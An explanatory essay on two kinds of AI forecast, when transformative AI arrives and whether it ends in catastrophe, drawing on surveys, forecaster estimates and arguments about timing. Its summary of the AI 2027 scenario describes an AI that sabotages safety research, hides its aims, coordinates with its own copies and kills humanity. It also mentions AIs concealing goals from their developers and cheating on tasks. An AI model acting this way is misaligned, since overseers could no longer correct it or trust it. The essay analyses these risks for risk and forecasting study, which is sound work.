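# When transformative AI arrives and how it goes: two kinds of forecast

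## What do forecasts of timing and forecasts of outcome each claim?

Predictions about advanced artificial intelligence come in two kinds. A forecast of timing, usually called an AI timeline, is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability or effect. For example, someone might put even odds on AI doing all office work by 2035. A forecast of outcome is a probability that the development of advanced AI ends well or badly, by some stated definition, such as a one in ten chance that AI wipes out humanity. It doesn't have to include a date.

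These forecasts come from varied sources. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys thousands of academics who publish on machine learning. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, builds mathematical models of AI progress and publishes its members' own probabilities alongside those from the models. Heads of AI companies give dates in interviews, often without saying exactly what they expect to happen then. The numbers can look comparable when they are not, mostly because the forecasters define their terms differently.

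### Arrival of what?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

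Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser (2026) interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, dates it to the first large language models, because they could do things they weren't directly trained to do. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less text, and with far less computing power, than today's models need. "AGI by 2030" therefore came true years ago by Agüera y Arcas's definition, but by Bach's it is a bold prediction about a machine that does not yet exist. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the term for this reason and writes "human-level AI" instead. Toner likes that this phrase sounds vaguer, because it makes readers immediately ask "human-level at what?"

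Forecasters who want a question with a definite answer define their own milestones. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses the terms "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor". The three most specific milestones below come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Milestone | What has to be true |
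|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A company developing AGI would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
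| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can do all AI research, so that a company would sooner rely on it alone than on the best human team without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | In almost every kind of cognitive work, AI matches or beats the leading human specialists |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task |
| Transformative AI | AI has an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution |

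The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence also requires the AI's lead over the best humans to be about twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

The date in a forecast depends on the milestone. When members of the AI Futures Project chart their dates for "AGI", they mean TED-AI, a more demanding standard than the Automated Coder, so a reader who takes their date for automated coding as a date for AGI will think they expect AGI sooner than they do. The gap between milestones is much larger in the AI Impacts survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported even odds of HLMI by 2047 but even odds of full automation of labor only by 2116. Those two dates are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every job.

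A precise definition can make a forecast less useful. Anyone can check whether AI is able to replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, but Toby Ord, who studies AI governance at Oxford, wants to know by when people must have made AI safe. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines* (2026), he objects that a date for the remote-jobs milestone would leave him with a further forecast to make, of how that date relates to his deadline. He therefore forecasts transformative AI, accepting that nobody may be able to name the exact year it arrived.

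### What developers could build and what they will build

Even when the milestone is clear, a forecast date may refer to when somebody could build such a system or to when somebody does. AI Impacts asked when it could be built. Its instruction on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was "Think feasibility, not adoption". It counted a narrower task, such as folding laundry, as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to, regardless of whether any laboratory would.

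AI Impacts also told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This makes 2047 a conditional forecast, meaning one made on the assumption that something else happens. A respondent who feared a great war in the 2030s had to set that fear aside. For any given year, the probability that a system exists can be no higher than the probability that developers are able to build it, and wars, laws, shortages of money and second thoughts can all make it lower. The Automated Coder milestone requires the system to exist, since a company cannot prefer an AI to its engineers until it has the AI.

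This difference may explain part of the gap between 2047 and 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they note that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted, and that some respondents may have pictured employers replacing their staff, despite the instructions. They also wonder whether considering truck drivers, surgeons and two other occupations first affected the date respondents gave for all occupations. If so, the gap of about seventy years reflects how the survey asked its questions more than how AI will develop.

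### Mode, median and tail

Most careful forecasters spread their probability over many years, but newspapers then report only one of them. For example, a forecaster might give TED-AI a 22% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 14% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 36% after 2030.

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027, though this forecaster thinks there is a 78% chance that TED-AI does not arrive that year. The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely. The cumulative probability is 22% by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2028 and 54% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029. The tail is the 36% beyond 2030, and the figures don't show whether it lies mostly in the early 2030s or stretches past 2080. Both "most likely in 2027" and "probably not before 2029" accurately describe this forecast.

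Real distributions are skewed the same way. In the AI Futures Project's post of December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The median is five years after the 10% date but more than fifty years before the 90% date. This skew is natural because a milestone that hasn't been reached can only arrive in the future, and there is no limit to how late it can be.

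Survey researchers have to build such curves from very few answers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a gamma distribution to them (a standard curve that starts at zero and can have a long right-hand tail), and averaged everyone's curves. The 2047 figure is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, which need not be the median of the respondents' own medians. The results also depended heavily on the form of the question. Half the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years. The figure was 34 years for the other half, who were given years and asked for probabilities.

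### Which outcome, and on what assumption?

A forecast of outcome assigns probabilities to states of the world instead of dates. The worst outcome is human extinction. In permanent disempowerment, people survive but never regain control of their future. Less severe outcomes include disasters from which the world recovers, such as someone using AI to help start an epidemic that kills millions. The best outcomes include great and rapid gains in human welfare. A person can assign sizeable probabilities to both the best and the worst outcomes.

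Most public argument reduces forecasts of outcome to one number, p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. What counts as comparable depends on the speaker. AI Impacts asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in a single question. But in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on an online forum, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. *P(doom|AGI) is high*, an essay that puts the risk at about 90%, defines doom as the loss of most of humanity's potential, though its author pictures this more or less as everyone being killed. A commenter on the post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* wants to separate AI takeover, human extinction, extinction through takeover and the loss of all future value, and expects quite different probabilities for each. An AI that seized power might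 leave people alive, and a weapon designed with AI's help might wipe people out without any AI seizing power.

The number also depends on what the speaker takes for granted. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complains that people who use the term talk past each other, and a reader who replied to King suggested splitting it into p(AGI), the chance that AGI comes at all, and p(doom | AGI), where the upright bar means "given that". With a deadline, and on the simplifying assumption that AI causes a catastrophe only after AGI exists, the two fit together like this:

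P(doom by 2030) = P(AGI by 2030) × P(doom by 2030 | AGI by 2030)

Take the imaginary forecaster from before, treat TED-AI as AGI, and add the opinion that one arrival in ten would end in catastrophe before the deadline. The result is 0.64 × 0.10, or 6.4%. A second forecaster gives AGI by 2030 only an 8% chance but thinks that four arrivals in five would end that way, which is 0.08 × 0.80, again 6.4%. The two agree on p(doom) by 2030 and on almost nothing else. If both are nearly sure that AGI will have come by 2100, and neither changes their mind about the danger, their figures for 2100 are about 10% and 80%. Another of King's readers had people like the second forecaster in mind: they doubt that current language models lead to AGI, expect real AGI to be hard to control, and so report a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100. (Whether the danger really stays the same whenever AGI arrives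 is a separate matter.)

The condition "given AGI" is itself loose. A third reader objected that people usually treat p(doom) as fixed, without accounting for what is done about the danger, when effective worldwide regulation might lower it a great deal. In the discussion of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a commenter raised a similar problem with asking how likely doom is if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques. Developers will use whatever techniques exist at the time, the commenter argued, so a person could give a very high probability of doom under that condition and a much lower one for the path the world is actually on.

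AI Impacts asked researchers about timing and outcome separately. It asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible. Another question began, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2035 and one who expects it in 2120 can give the same answer. The separation is not perfect, because each of them presumably imagines HLMI arriving in the sort of world they expect at that date.

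Three further questions were directly about extinction or disempowerment, and respondents were not told to assume HLMI. Each respondent saw only one of the three. The first covered "future AI advances" in general, with no deadline, and the second was the same but limited to the next 100 years. A respondent who is sure that HLMI is two centuries away, and that no weaker AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, could consistently give a 50% chance of an "extremely bad" effect and a zero risk over the next 100 years. The third question covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This is one way AI advances could lead to those outcomes, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, yet the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the first question.

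Takeoff, the period between AGI or a similar milestone and far more powerful AI, is a third quantity alongside timing and outcome. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, separates takeoff from timelines in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). There, timelines cover the time until an Automated Coder or Superhuman AI Researcher, and takeoff covers the time from then to superintelligence. AI Impacts asked separate questions about takeoff, including how likely machines are to become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and within thirty.

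## Can someone know how AI will turn out without knowing when?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, think it is possible to know how AI will turn out without knowing when. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, forecasts the outcome, but they don't forecast the timing. They describe the outcome as an "easy call" and the date as a "hard call".

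### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares think that human extinction by superintelligence is predictable even without knowing the details of how it would happen. Their book compares it to easier predictions, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn. Similarly, an ice cube dropped into hot water will have melted ten minutes later, though nobody can work out where each of its molecules will be. The result is almost certain in these cases because nearly every way the details could go leads to it.

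In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare their position on timing to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. Szilard had been the first to predict nuclear chain reactions, but they point out that he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, however useful that would have been.

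They also cite forecasters' misses. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the community's predicted date for "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2037 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters, people who consistently win forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence might take another ten years or might follow from a breakthrough tomorrow. They see a strong chance that nobody will know the date until it is too late for governments to act.

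The comparison with Szilard supports only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Szilard knew from physics how much energy a chain reaction could release, so he could know that a bomb would be terrible without knowing when anyone would build one. He could not know from physics whether people would go on to destroy civilization with such bombs. Many people later expected nuclear war to do so within decades. Quirk notes at the end of the review that they were right about the danger but underestimated humanity's ability to avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, would have aims of its own. But then they need a way to know what a machine that nobody has built yet will do.

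### Predicting the end without the steps

Yudkowsky explained how this might be possible in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. Someone who plays chess badly can't guess Garry Kasparov's next move against a weaker grandmaster, but can still predict that Kasparov will win. A visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns, but confidently expects to arrive, even without knowing where in the city the trip starts.

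The visitor can predict this because they know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, is good enough at planning to manage it, and knows the city. If any of the three is missing, the prediction fails.

Some endpoints are predictable even though nobody is aiming at them. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, gave the example of coin tosses. Each toss is unpredictable, but a long run will come out close to half heads. The ice cube melts for a similar reason. In such cases, the forecaster needs to know how chance spreads the results and that almost all possible paths lead to the same endpoint.

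Yudkowsky and Soares use both kinds of reasoning to argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction. They expect it to beat humanity, as they expect Kasparov to win at chess, because it would be much better at getting what it wants, though they admit they can't say how it would win. But Kasparov's fans know he wants to win, and nobody knows what a superintelligence would want. Engineers don't design an AI's aims but adjust hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and the book argues that systems made this way do things their developers never intended. So Yudkowsky and Soares reason about the machine's aims much as they do about the lottery. They think very few of the aims it might end up with would leave room for people, and conclude that it will almost certainly have one that doesn't.

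The argument's weak point is its comparison with a lottery. A ticket is almost sure to lose because the draw gives every combination the same chance. If the organizers were trying to make your numbers come up, and you didn't know how good they were at it, you could no longer be confident of losing. AI developers are trying to do something similar when they train systems to behave well. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds today's language models surprisingly friendly. In *My AI Opinions*, he suggests that training a model toward some good behavior may also teach it much of the rest of human values. He also gives the opposing argument that many current AIs already cheat on their tasks. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine Reason, objects that a system too complex to analyze isn't necessarily dangerous. It argues that people grew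 food for thousands of years without understanding biochemistry, and that complex systems can correct themselves.

According to a review in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the aims its developers intend, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third question matters because the airport prediction assumes that the friend will be driving. If other people have years to choose a different driver or cancel the trip, a forecast made today has to account for what they will do.

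Even genuine easy calls sometimes turn out wrong. Quirk searched the book for the phrase and found examples such as the predictions that a chess program will beat you and that chess programs won't throw away their queens. Another example is a prediction anyone might have made in 1972, that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die in a plane crash. She survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a reason for hope.

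### Does ignorance of the date show ignorance of the effects?

Dates are hard to predict because nobody knows which inventions are still missing. The most natural objection is that someone who doesn't know this can't know what the finished machine will be like either, and so can't know that it will kill everyone. If AGI needs a method quite unlike today's, as some researchers believe, evidence about how today's systems acquire their aims may not apply to it.

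Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related complaint about evidence. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that has passed some test, not for an actual unfriendly superintelligence, which would be an unreasonable demand. They call a theory of how AIs get their aims "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none that anyone can check on earlier systems. The book's main chapter on why AIs would have the wrong aims relies on a dialogue between two aliens and a story about an imaginary AI company, and they found almost no experimental research in it.

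Yudkowsky has also been wrong about a date. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he argued until at least 1999, when he was about 20, that transformative nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and would cause extinction by default. The technology never came, so his forecast of extinction has not been tested and can't be counted as either correct or false.

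The best reply to the objection is that the two forecasts need different knowledge, so not knowing the date is no evidence of not knowing the effects. A seismologist who studies a city on a fault may have no idea whether the next great earthquake will come this year or in eighty years, but can say with confidence that it will bring down the old brick buildings. Predicting the date requires knowing how strain builds up deep underground, while predicting the damage requires knowing how brick walls behave when they shake, which engineers can test at any time. Likewise, the date of superintelligence depends on budgets, chips and the number of ideas still missing, but its effects might depend on features that any superintelligence would share.

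However, the seismologist has watched brick walls fall. Yudkowsky and Soares need comparable evidence, such as signs from existing systems that training tends to produce aims hostile to people and that better training won't fix this. Barnett and colleagues are asking for more or less the same thing. Anyone who is sure that superintelligence will be harmless needs such evidence too, since nobody has tested that claim on a superintelligence either. Quirk is persuaded by the book's more modest point that even readers who can't judge the whole argument should be able to tell that "everything is going to be fine" is not an easy call. Quirk accepts that machines will greatly exceed human minds and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but doubts that it would certainly choose to. Quirk still thinks nobody should build one, whether the risk is 10%, 50% or 90%.

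Someone can know a fair amount about the outcome without knowing the date. They can know that the technology would be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and that nobody has shown how to prevent one. Being nearly certain of extinction requires more evidence than the easy calls provide.

### Does the date matter at all?

Some people make a stronger claim, that the risk is completely independent of the date. On this view it makes no difference whether superintelligence comes in five years or in twenty, during the present boom or after a decade in which progress stalls. Nobody knows how to make something smarter than people without endangering everyone, and so it matters only that it will come within the lifetime of people now alive. In the notation used earlier, the claim is that

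P(doom | superintelligence in 2030) = P(doom | superintelligence in 2050)

and the same for any other pair of years.

The easy call argument doesn't show that the arrival date makes no difference to the danger. People on a coast may not know when a hurricane will arrive, but whether it arrives before or after they leave matters a great deal. The premise that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely is about the present, and it will still hold in 2050 only if nobody learns how by then. People who say the date doesn't matter usually add that researchers can begin work on the problem today, but if that work does any good, a later arrival should be less dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want an international agreement to stop advancing AI, so they don't treat time as worthless.

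Other forecasters also think the extra time would reduce the risk. Alexander thinks p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a company that gives an excellent safety team plenty of computing power and years to do the work than with one that rushes a mediocre team. (Only part of this difference is due to time, since the teams differ too.) Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project want the last stages of development to take perhaps a decade or more. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as saying the world is "on track for this really scary status quo", in which those stages take a single year. He and Kokotajlo argue that slower development would reduce the danger of losing control of AI and give governments time to make policy.

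The claim is more reasonable as advice about what to worry about. A thirty-year-old who expects superintelligence by 2060 has almost as much reason to care about the outcome as one who expects it by 2030. But the date matters when deciding what to do about it, because some projects take decades, such as first raising human intelligence so that smarter people can work on the problem.

### One date, two endings

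*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of advanced AI, shows how a single forecast of timing can fit opposite outcomes. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because it was roughly their most likely year for AGI, though their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035.

In the story, OpenBrain uses each AI it builds to speed up research on the next. By early 2026 its progress on algorithms is 50% faster than people could manage alone. China steals the company's Agent-2 model in 2027, which brings the Chinese company DeepCent close behind OpenBrain. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed, and they make a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week.

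Agent-4 does not have the aims its makers intended. Training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check. OpenBrain's safety team notices that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage that research. Probes of its internal activity suggest it is thinking a lot about deception and AI takeover. None of this is proof, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After someone leaks the team's memo to The New York Times, a committee of ten people from the company and the government has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

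In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims, and politicians and generals come to rely on Agent-5's advice. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a peace treaty whose real purpose is to put a single jointly designed AI in charge. Life gets much better for a while, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to building more factories, the AI kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

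In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate and brings in dozens of outside experts. They question the copies separately, catch them contradicting one another, and shut Agent-4 down. The company then builds a weaker model, Safer-1, that reasons in plain English, so people can read its plans. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the country's lead, the president gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals. Later models turn out to have the right aims, and people survive into an age of abundance and space travel. A small committee still controls the AIs, and the scenario leaves open whether it gives up that power.

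Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown, a gap too small for any survey of AI timelines to detect. The endings differ because of two votes on a committee of ten, followed by a good deal of luck. The scenario can't show that a real vote would matter so much, since its authors decided what each vote would lead to. But it does show that they believe a forecast of 2027 leaves the outcome undecided. They clearly also think the risk depends on timing, because in their story a delay of a few months at the right moment saves nearly everyone.

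The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them at each step. They then wanted to show a more hopeful path from the same starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the second ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good result from a bad situation. Lifland gave more reasons for writing a second ending in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP. The team wanted to see what success would look like and which decisions would make the difference. They also worried that readers of a single ending would think them more confident in it than they were.

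The AI 2027 team tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They gave up because they could not find a realistic way for the United States and China to allow that much time. In the slowdown ending they published, the company's attempt to make its AIs safe happens to succeed, though the company is never sure that they have the right aims. In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms of MIRI calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". The team recommends neither ending and agrees that the slowdown makes optimistic technical assumptions.

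### Who holds which views?

Real forecasters also combine the two kinds of forecast in different ways, though few of them give numbers for both.

Kokotajlo expects advanced AI soon and is very worried about it. According to a podcast summary by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, his dates are earlier than Lifland's, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world adopts his team's plan for a slow, internationally verified approach. The team thinks there is only a 5–20% chance that anyone will carry out something like that plan and considers every alternative worse, so his overall probability of catastrophe must be higher than 15%.

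Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects it just as soon but is much more hopeful. Ord's *Broad Timelines* reports that Amodei considers genius-level AI "almost certain" within five years. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's essay on what could go right, describes such AI producing a century of technological progress in a decade but gives no probability for that outcome. Amodei also warns publicly about catastrophic risks. Another optimist, Sergey, broadly accepts the dates in *AI 2027* in *LessDoom* but disputes its choice of two endings, and also gives no probability.

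The forecasters described earlier who report a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100 fit the combination of a later date and a bad outcome better than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction whenever superintelligence comes, but they don't predict that it will come late. They give no date, and their institute's page *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* says that nothing rules out superintelligence within the next year.

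*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is a good example of a later date paired with a milder outcome. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander counts Narayanan and Kapoor among the smart people who seem to think that AGI might not come until after 2045. Their title suggests the milder outcome because it classes AI with earlier inventions. Alexander quotes no median date or probability of catastrophe from them. Barnett and colleagues also lean toward the milder outcome, though in their essay they criticize other people's forecasts of doom more than they make a forecast of their own.

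Alexander gives numbers for both questions and doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. He puts even odds on AI that can do 90% of knowledge work by 2034. He then gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he sees a 30% chance of some other permanent harm, such as a dictatorship or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. Assuming that AIs which want to eliminate humanity succeed, the total is

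0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.44

so Alexander thinks a good outcome is slightly more likely than a permanently bad one. His median for the time between AGI and the point at which people could no longer stop it is ten years. Someone who knew only that he expects AGI around 2034 could easily think he expects the greatest danger then too, when he expects it years later.

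## How does the date of arrival change the risk?

Anyone who thinks the danger depends on when AGI arrives needs more than one date and one probability to work out the total. They have to divide the future into periods, estimate how dangerous an arrival would be in each, and average those estimates, giving more weight to the likelier periods:

Total risk = the sum, over all periods, of P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(catastrophe | AGI arrives in the period)

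The first factor comes from a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The second is a forecast of how things will go if it arrives in that period.

### A worked example from 2022

Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, published both sets of numbers in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum. There had been many surveys on when AGI would arrive or how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, but he knew of none on how the risk varied with the arrival date. He called his numbers exploratory.

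The first three columns of figures below give Lifland's estimates and their products. The last two show what happens if someone with his views moves 19 percentage points of probability from after 2060 to the 2030s.

| AGI arrives | Risk if it arrives then | Chance it arrives then | Contribution to total risk | Chance after the move | Contribution after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 1% | 0.65% |
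| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.80% | 8% | 4.80% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.40% | 47% | 25.85% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.50% | 25% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.10% | 19% | 8.55% |
| Total | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 52.35% |

These numbers are out of date, since the first period is over and Lifland now expects advanced AI much sooner. But they are a good example of how little a large change of date can affect the total risk. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the move brings the median forward from about 2050 to late 2038. The 19% of probability that moved already carried a 45% risk, which rises to 55%, so the total risk increases by only 19% × (55% − 45%) = 1.9 percentage points.

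The risk from arrivals before 2040 rises much more, from 20.85% to 31.3%, because each point that moves into the 2030s brings its full 55% risk with it. Dates therefore matter far more to the risk by a fixed year than to the total. With Lifland's estimates for each period, no change of dates could ever push the total below 45% or above 65%, whereas the risk from arrivals before 2040 could be anything from zero to 65%. (A catastrophe might follow some years after AGI, so this isn't quite the same as the risk of catastrophe before 2040.)

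Arrival dates affect the total risk more for forecasters who think the danger falls steeply with time. Max Harms of MIRI reports that Daniel Kokotajlo is much less pessimistic about superintelligence that arrives after 2030 than before. Harms agrees, and thinks humanity is probably safe if it gets to 2050 without a huge disaster and without having handed the planet over to AI. For a forecaster who starts with Lifland's dates but puts the risk at 80% for arrivals before 2040 and 20% for later ones, the same 19-point move raises the total from 42.2% to 53.6%.

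The table also has no row for "never". AGI can't cause a catastrophe if it never arrives, so moving 19 percentage points of probability from "never" to the 2030s would add 10.45 points to the total risk. A forecaster who says "not this century" should therefore say whether they expect AGI later or never.

### Why an earlier date could be more dangerous

Lifland's estimates fall from 65% to 45% because he thought extra time would help in some of the ways things could go well. He gave a 10% chance that making AI safe would be fairly easy, in which case the date hardly matters. He gave another 20% to success mostly through hard technical work, where he thought extra time would help most. He gave the last 20% to success through technical work with a lot of help from governments and companies that agree to slow down. He wasn't sure whether a later date would help or hurt in that case, but guessed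 that it would help slightly.

Kokotajlo makes the strongest case that safety research needs years. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarized, Rodriguez, the host, asks him why companies can't fix problems as they appear, as she expects OpenAI to do after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He answers that the worst failures may stay hidden, because a capable AI with the wrong aims might realize that its developers would correct it and conceal those aims until it no longer needed to. Developers may also have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence, and those delays add up. Safety measures may themselves take extra time. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might manage it in a few years.

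If Kokotajlo is right, an arrival in 2028 is much more dangerous than one in 2045. But extra years help little if the problem is easy or if research makes almost no progress on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) finds a similar pattern in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he calculates how long people alive today should want to wait. In his model, the best delay is usually longest when safety research makes slow but real progress.

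A later date would also give institutions more time. Legislatures usually respond to problems after they appear, then need years to draft, pass and enforce a law. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord expects that transformative AI arriving in 2028 would probably come from a laboratory recklessly using AI to improve AI, under the same president and with the same leading companies as today. By 2035, he thinks, AI might have caused double-digit unemployment, and voters might want regulation that no politician would propose now. International agreements also need equipment. Kokotajlo is still urging engineers to build and test devices that would let the United States and China check each other's data centers. If AGI came very soon, the two governments might want a deal but have no way to enforce it.

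More time also allows more warning events, accidents serious enough to frighten people but not to ruin the world. Such events could persuade a government that had resisted every argument, which is why Lifland guessed that a later date would slightly help cooperation. However, they help only with dangers that become visible early, so they would do more to prepare people for criminals misusing AI than for the patient, deceptive AI that Kokotajlo describes.

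### Why an earlier date could be safer

Some people think AGI would be safer if it came soon. Sam Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 statement of OpenAI's strategy, that many people at the company considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest combination. He argued that companies would find it easier to coordinate and that there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that developers could suddenly turn to building more powerful AI. If chips pile up for years while AI progress stalls, the last stages may go very fast once progress resumes.

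Two writers outside OpenAI tried to give this view its best defense in the essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though neither fully believes it. They concede that a late AGI followed by an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, but argue that the takeoff is more likely to be slow if AGI comes early.

In 2023 there was a strong case that coordination would be easier if transformative AI arrived sooner. Only a handful of laboratories were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most said they took the dangers seriously. Training also needed so much computing power that nobody could do it secretly. With time, new companies would catch up, employees would leave to found rivals, and China would join the race. Lifland similarly worried that the leaders of a later race might not care about safety at all. Ord adds that by 2035, American export controls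 may have pushed China into building a better chip industry than the West's, and people who warned of catastrophe may have lost influence because none had happened.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, cite an analysis estimating that the best Chinese models are about four months behind the best American ones, though they suspect the real gap is larger. This fits the prediction that coordination would get harder, but it also weakens the argument for hurrying now, because Western companies no longer have the field to themselves. Supporters of delay expect coordination to become easier later because the danger will become too obvious for governments to ignore.

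The other argument for an early date is that researchers learn more from powerful systems than from weak ones. Bostrom expects moderate progress on safety until AGI exists and then a "safety windfall", because researchers can test the real system and get its help. He pictures some weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and very slow progress after that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that research cuts the risk by 5% of its current level each year before AGI, but by half in the first year after it. One year of work on the finished system would then reduce the risk as much as 13 to 14 years of work beforehand.

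Whether that favors an early arrival depends on how much time the world gains after AGI for each month it gives up before. One reader of the essay guessed that better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as better chips. A pause would then gain six months now and lose three months later, because chips would keep improving. On that guess, pausing increases the danger only if a month with powerful systems is worth more than two months now. Another reader put the ratio at ten to one. Neither reader based the figure on measurement.

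Harms thinks the argument is out of date. If developers had paused long ago, he says, safety researchers might have spent years studying the wrong kind of system. But researchers now do useful work on existing models and no longer need companies to rush ahead to reveal the problems. Another reader of the essay objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company that hurries is certain to bring AGI closer but may not get the slow takeoff it hoped for.

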